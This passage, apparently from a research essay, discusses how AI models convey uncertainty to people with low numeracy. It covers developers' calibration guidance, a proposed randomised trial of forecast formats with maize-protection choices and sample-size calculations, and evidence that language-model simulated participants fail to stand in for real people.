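Like the Canadian intelligence analysts, the assistant could also give a count and a word together, as in "About 7 out of 10 answers like this were right, so this one is probably right, but check the label." The count narrows what users might take "probably" to mean, and the word helps users who have trouble interpreting the count.

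Combining a word with a count makes the message longer, and the word still influences people, so the count should probably come first. Tests of the IPCC scale also showed that adding a number doesn't guarantee understanding.

Even so, when an assistant knows nothing about its user, the most sensible default is to give a count together with a word, and a percentage on request, because this doesn't depend on a guess that has to be right more than nine times in ten. But an assistant without a record of marked answers would have to explain in words what it is unsure about.

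### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The 2025 versions rank a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the spec, models should express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. By default, they should use conversational language and avoid percentages unless the user asks for them.

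This ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it can't determine whether a model that is 60% sure should answer or admit ignorance. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose would supply that figure.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. The constitution doesn't prescribe words, percentages or counts for expressing uncertainty.

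Neither company's guidance on uncertainty mentions the user's numeracy. OpenAI's default spares people percentages they can't understand, but it relies on phrases such as "I think", which less numerate people also interpret less consistently. Anthropic's wording gives the assistant more freedom in how it expresses uncertainty. If a user takes "70%" to mean a 50% chance, the assistant has conveyed less confidence than it had, even though everything it said was true. A rule that covered this case would have to address what the user understood as well as what the assistant said.

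## Testing formats with people of different numeracy

Developers have little evidence about which formats work for people who can't read a percentage. A trial could provide that evidence, mostly with methods that researchers already use. Kerwin and Pandey, for example, asked villagers in Malawi to state a belief, gave half of them a count, and asked again. A trial of formats would also need to assign people to formats at random, test their numeracy, and give them a choice with real money at stake.

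### A proposed trial

Each participant would go through five steps:

1. Take a short numeracy test, read aloud by an interviewer.
2. Hear about a farmer with maize drying in the open, and say how likely it is to rain within three days.
3. Receive the assistant's forecast in one of four formats, chosen at random: a word, a percentage, a count, or a count with a word.
4. Say again how likely rain is.
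5. Decide whether to pay to protect the maize.

The forecasts would come from past weather records, so that rain followed 70% of the three-day spells used for a 70% forecast. After the participant decides, the interviewer would draw one of those spells at random and check whether rain followed it. Forecasts should range from 10% to 90%, because otherwise a participant could do well by always answering "seven".

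For the decision, participants receive maize worth 100 tokens, which they can later exchange for money. They say whether they would pay 20, 40, 60 or 80 tokens to protect it from rain, and a random draw decides which price counts. If the chance of rain is 70%, someone who understands this and wants the highest average payoff agrees to pay 20, 40 or 60 tokens, but not 80. Someone who took the message to mean 50% agrees to only 20 or 40, and someone who thought rain was certain agrees to all four prices.

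A cautious person might pay 80 even if they understand the forecast. Random assignment spreads cautious people evenly across the formats, so the formats can still be compared, but the choice is a poor measure of one person's belief. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two methods, proposed by the economist Edi Karni, that avoid this problem. Participants can win the same prize either if the event happens or through a lottery with known odds, so their attitude to risk should not matter. In the "declarative" method, they name the lottery odds that would make the two options equally attractive. In the "clock" method, the lottery's odds rise until they prefer the lottery. The clock method was more accurate when enough participants were naive about the procedure. An interviewer could imitate it with a bag of ten beads, one black, and ask, "Would you rather win if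 it rains, or if you draw a black bead?" The interviewer would then swap in more black beads until the answer changes.

Asking participants what they believe before they see the message may affect their answer afterward, since people like to appear consistent. To check this, researchers could leave out the first question for a randomly chosen fifth of participants and compare their answers with the others'.

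### Belief, memory and disagreement

The answer in step 4 is the received probability, which researchers can use to calculate the communication error. Two more questions would help explain any gap between the answer and the forecast. "What did the assistant tell you?" tests memory, and "How likely does the assistant think rain is?" tests interpretation. A participant who answers "7 out of 10" to both but puts the chance of rain at 4 out of 10 has understood the message and disagrees with it. Kerwin and Pandey could not separate misunderstanding from disbelief with their data.

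The interviewer should ask again a few weeks later. Kerwin and Pandey questioned people immediately after giving them the information and again one to four months later, and the effect of the information seemed to weaken over that time. They suggest that people had since heard things from friends that were closer to their original beliefs.

### Right and wrong advice

A second task would measure appropriate reliance. Participants would answer yes-or-no questions about farming, see the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked for a decision both before and after the advice. The first answer matters because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when people already agreed with the advice, keeping their answer doesn't show whether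 they relied on it.

Suppose participants who see one format give 1,000 answers. They are right 600 times on their own, the assistant is right 700 times, and the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. The participants and the assistant then disagree 460 times, and the participants might react as follows.

| When they disagreed | Followed the assistant | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right (280) | 180 | 100 |
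| Assistant wrong (180) | 60 | 120 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two rates that summarise such a table. In this one, people accepted 180 of 280 pieces of right advice, or 64%, and rejected 120 of 180 pieces of wrong advice, or 67%. Someone who always follows the assistant would score 100% and 0%, and someone who tosses a coin would score 50% on both. A format that raises the acceptance rate for right advice by 10 points and lowers the rejection rate for wrong advice by 10 makes people more trusting but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

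Leaving out people's first answers would make them look more gullible than they were. They ended up with the assistant's wrong answer 180 times out of 300, but in 120 of those cases they had made the same mistake before seeing the assistant's answer.

The first answers also show how much people could have improved, which is one reason *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives for collecting them. Suppose a calibrated assistant is 90% sure of half its answers and 50% sure of the rest. Always following it would make 70% of final answers right. The best strategy, following it only when it is 90% sure, would make 75% right. The people in the table got 72% right, so they gained two of the five percentage points that the confidence figures could have given them.

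Asking people how much they trust the assistant can't replace these measures. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, including when both are wrong.

### Errors and weeks of use

Raees and Papangelis also find that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time. A field version of the trial could give each participant two real forecasts a week for eight weeks, always in the same format. Over those 16 forecasts, almost everyone would see at least one that seemed wrong.

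After each dry spell, the interviewer could ask, "Was the assistant wrong?" Someone who understood "7 out of 10" would know that one dry spell doesn't show that it was. The researchers could then measure trust by whether the participant answers the next call and acts on the next forecast.

Regret is harder to interpret because people can regret good decisions. A farmer who spends a little to protect the maize from a 70% chance of rain has made a good decision, but may still regret the expense if it stays dry. A format could reduce this regret by discouraging farmers from protecting their maize, which would cost them more in the long run. The trial should therefore record regret separately for good and bad decisions.

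People may learn to use an unfamiliar format over eight weeks, or stop paying attention to it, so researchers should compare the first weeks with the last. They also need to find out who drops out. Kerwin and Pandey interviewed 1,292 of their 1,503 participants again (86%). If the people most confused by percentages left the percentage group, percentages would look easier to understand than they are.

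### Why preferences are a poor guide

People do not reliably prefer the format they understand best, so asking which one they like is no substitute for testing their understanding, though it would be much easier. In the stroke study by Scalia and colleagues, for example, most participants preferred bar graphs but understood icon arrays about as well.

*Graph literacy matters*, a survey of people eligible for Medicaid by Marie-Anne Durand and others, supports the same conclusion. Average comprehension was 1.91 out of 3 for tables, 1.85 for bar graphs and 1.80 for icon arrays. People who preferred icon arrays tended to have lower graph literacy than those who preferred tables, so the format with the lowest scores appealed to some of the people who most needed help. The scores also weaken the case for bar graphs over icon arrays that Scalia and colleagues drew from this survey, because those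 two formats differed by only 0.05 points and the significant difference was between tables and icon arrays.

People can also misjudge their own understanding. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, found two studies in which people felt they understood words better than graphs, and one in which tests showed they understood graphs better.

Familiarity may explain some preferences. In one of the trials in *Effect of different visual presentations on the public's comprehension of prognostic information*, a third of participants ranked the bar graph first, and 14% chose the pictograph, a type of icon array. But every group gave its highest ranking to the format it had just used, except the pictograph group, which ranked the pictograph and bar graph equally. Someone asked to choose between "70%" and "7 out of 10" may likewise pick whichever they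 have seen more often.

Preferences still matter if people stop using a format they dislike. The field trial would show this directly, because it records who keeps answering the calls.

### The question can favour a format

The way participants answer can favor one format over another. If they have to answer with a percentage, someone who hears "70%" can repeat the number without understanding it, while someone who hears "7 out of 10" has to convert it first. Counting out beans instead lets people who never learned percentages answer, but it favors "7 out of 10", because anyone who heard "seven" can put down seven beans.

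The invented communication errors below show how much this could matter.

| Message | Answer as a percentage | Answer in beans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70%" | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| "7 out of 10" | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

A study that used only the percentage question would find a quarter as much error with percentages as with counts, while one that used only beans would find counts five times better. A study that used both methods would find the two formats nearly equal. No study appears to have measured how much a format really gains from a matching answer method, but the effect could be present in existing results. Kerwin and Pandey gave their information as a count out of 100 and asked for answers in the same form, so some people may have repeated the number when questioned straight afterwards.

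Half of each format group, chosen at random, should therefore answer in percentages and the other half in beans. This doesn't require more people, since the comparison between formats can average over both halves. Forecasts should be multiples of 10%, so that they convert to beans without rounding. Interviewers should also record every "I don't know", because dropping people who couldn't answer the percentage question would remove many of the participants the trial is meant to study.

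Researchers can use nested events to test how well people use each response method. After asking about rain within three days, the interviewer asks about rain within a week, which can't be less likely. Unlike in Malawi, the interviewer should clear the plate between the questions and not correct anyone. If 3% of less numerate participants contradict themselves with beans and 15% do so with percentages, the researchers should give more weight to their bean answers. The main analysis should include participants who contradict themselves, because confusion is part of what the researchers want to measure.

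The choice with tokens is a third check. It requires some arithmetic with money, but participants don't have to state a probability, so they can't succeed by repeating the assistant's number.

### How many people the trial needs

To compare the average beliefs that two formats produce, researchers need roughly

people per format = 16 × (spread ÷ difference)².

Testing 16 × (spread ÷ difference)² people per format gives an 80% chance, called 80% power, of a statistically significant result if the difference between formats is real. The spread is the standard deviation of people's beliefs, which was 20 to 30 percentage points in Kerwin and Pandey's data, depending on the question. With a spread of 25 points and a difference of 5, the formula gives 16 × 5², or 400 people per format.

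Finding out whether the best format depends on numeracy takes many more people than finding out which format works best overall. Suppose counts bring less numerate people's beliefs 5 points closer to the forecast than percentages do, but make no difference to more numerate people. To detect this, researchers have to estimate the effect of the format in each half of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses half as many people, which doubles its variance, and the subtraction doubles the variance again. The trial therefore needs 1,600 people per format, four times as many as it would need to detect a 5-point effect across the whole sample. That comes to 3,200 people for two formats and 6,400 for four.

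These figures assume that half the participants have low numeracy. If only a tenth do, as might happen in an online panel, the number of people needed rises to about 4,400 per format. Giving each person several forecasts reduces it. If everyone judges ten forecasts in the same format, and the correlation between one person's errors is 0.3, about 600 people per format are enough.

A change in the spread of people's beliefs can matter more than a change in their average. Cutting the spread from 25 to 20 points would reduce the communication error by 0.0225, nine times as much as removing a bias of 5 points. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a test with about 170 people per format could detect the 0.0225 reduction.

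#### Small studies that found no effect of numeracy

The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. If researchers divided that many people between two formats, and scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, they would detect a 5-point difference in the effect of format between numeracy groups only about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it would need to be about 16 points. A non-significant result for numeracy in a study of this size therefore rules out only very large effects.

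Scalia and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 participants in total to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but the standard calculation gives 394 for each format. With about 200 people per format, they had roughly an even chance of detecting a difference that small.

The researchers concluded that the formats did equally well whatever people's skills. But icon arrays did somewhat better than bar graphs among people with high numeracy and graph literacy, and somewhat worse among the others. The advantage of icon arrays was about 15 points greater in the first group, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 32. The data are compatible with no difference between the groups, but also with one large enough that the better format would depend on people's skills. A trial of 3,200 people could give a much clearer answer.

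### Finding participants and checking translations

One disadvantage of online panels for this trial is that members have to read and type. Another is that few people join them in some countries. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people online in the United States, India and Kenya, but had to find participants in Nigeria through personal contacts because the platform had so few there. Everyone in the study described themselves as at least proficient in English.

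Kerwin and Pandey's approach suits this trial better. They drew a representative sample of sexually active adults from 70 randomly selected villages and interviewed them in person. Teams elsewhere could recruit through clinics, markets, adult education classes and farmers' phone lines. A phone interviewer could ask people to count out ten beans or maize kernels of their own. The numeracy test should include very easy questions, such as whether 10% is the same as 1 out of 10, because a test that is too hard would group people who can read a percentage with people who can't.

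Neighbours may discuss the forecasts and pass on the formats they were given. Kerwin and Pandey reduced this mixing by randomising whole villages and by first interviewing the villages that did not receive the information. A trial that assigned formats by village would need more people than one that assigned them to individuals, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

A poor translation could make a good format look bad. Two translators should therefore translate each message independently, and a third person who hasn't seen the original should translate both versions back. The researchers could then ask about twenty speakers with little schooling to explain each message in their own words and show the chance with beans. Some listeners might, for example, take "7 out of 10" to mean the seventh day of ten. The researchers should also check word order, because some languages, such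 as Chinese, name the total before the part. If two translations of the same format lead to different beliefs, the wording is probably the problem, and the researchers should test the format again.

### Can language models stand in for participants?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models are poor substitutes for human participants, especially for people with limited skills, although using them would cost far less than interviewing 3,200 people.

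#### Too many right answers

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 on a reading test. The pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, while models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader got 96–98% right. The newer and more capable models tended to be the least realistic. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

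The researchers then limited what the models could remember. A model read the text, noted up to four facts, and answered from those notes alone. This reduced the gap in average scores from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13. But the models still tended to fail on different questions from the pupils. The correlation between their success rates on each question and the pupils' was at most 0.38, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. This is the more serious failure for a trial of formats, because a simulation could produce the right number of mistakes overall and still show the wrong format causing them.

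The same problem appears with charts and financial numbers. Panda had a model take a chart-reading test as people with different levels of skill. It scored 75% both as someone who rarely sees charts and as an expert, while real people averaged 65%. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, asked simulated Europeans over 50 how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. Given only facts such as age, income and education, the model answered correctly almost every time, while many real people made mistakes or said they didn't know. Also giving it each person's answers to about 175 other survey questions helped, but it was still too accurate.

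#### Invented differences between groups

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that models overstate how much people's answers depend on the group they belong to. Across an American survey and an international one, four models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large, and sometimes produced gaps where real people had none. The larger models were no better. This is a particular danger for the trial, which mainly tests whether numeracy changes the effect of a format. A model prompted to answer as someone with low numeracy might choose counts only because articles in its training data recommend them for such people.

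More information about each person doesn't solve this. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a simulated version of each participant from answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their simulations 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's was only 0.20. The simulations' answers varied less than people's in 94% of outcomes. The simulations were also more rational than the people, and were more accurate for people with more education and income.

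#### Conversations and choices

Simulated users also behave differently from real people in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short when it played a customer, compared with 29% of real customers' messages. An assistant tested on these simulated users might never encounter someone who just says "ok". Seshadri and colleagues found that an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Among younger users, the simulations matched real results worst for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

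The choice with tokens would also be unreliable if the participants were simulated. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), people simulated by ChatGPT-4o were more risk-averse than real people in all four datasets. Simulated participants would probably pay too much to protect the maize, whatever the format.

#### Checking a simulation against the trial

Some researchers check simulated users only by asking experts whether they seem realistic. For *Ask or Answer* (2026), three PhD students rated how well simulated users with different levels of health literacy matched their assigned profiles in 100 conversations. Such ratings can reveal when a model stops playing its role, but not whether real people with low health literacy would have reacted the same way.

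The human trial would allow a stricter test of the simulation. Before the results were known, researchers would use the simulation to predict the average belief, the spread and the two reliance rates for every format and numeracy group. These predictions should at least be more accurate than assuming that everyone believes exactly the number they are told. At best, they could be expected to match the accuracy of using one random half of the real participants to predict the other half. A simulation that came close to this could help researchers reject bad wordings before the next trial, though people with low numeracy would still have to test the remaining ones.
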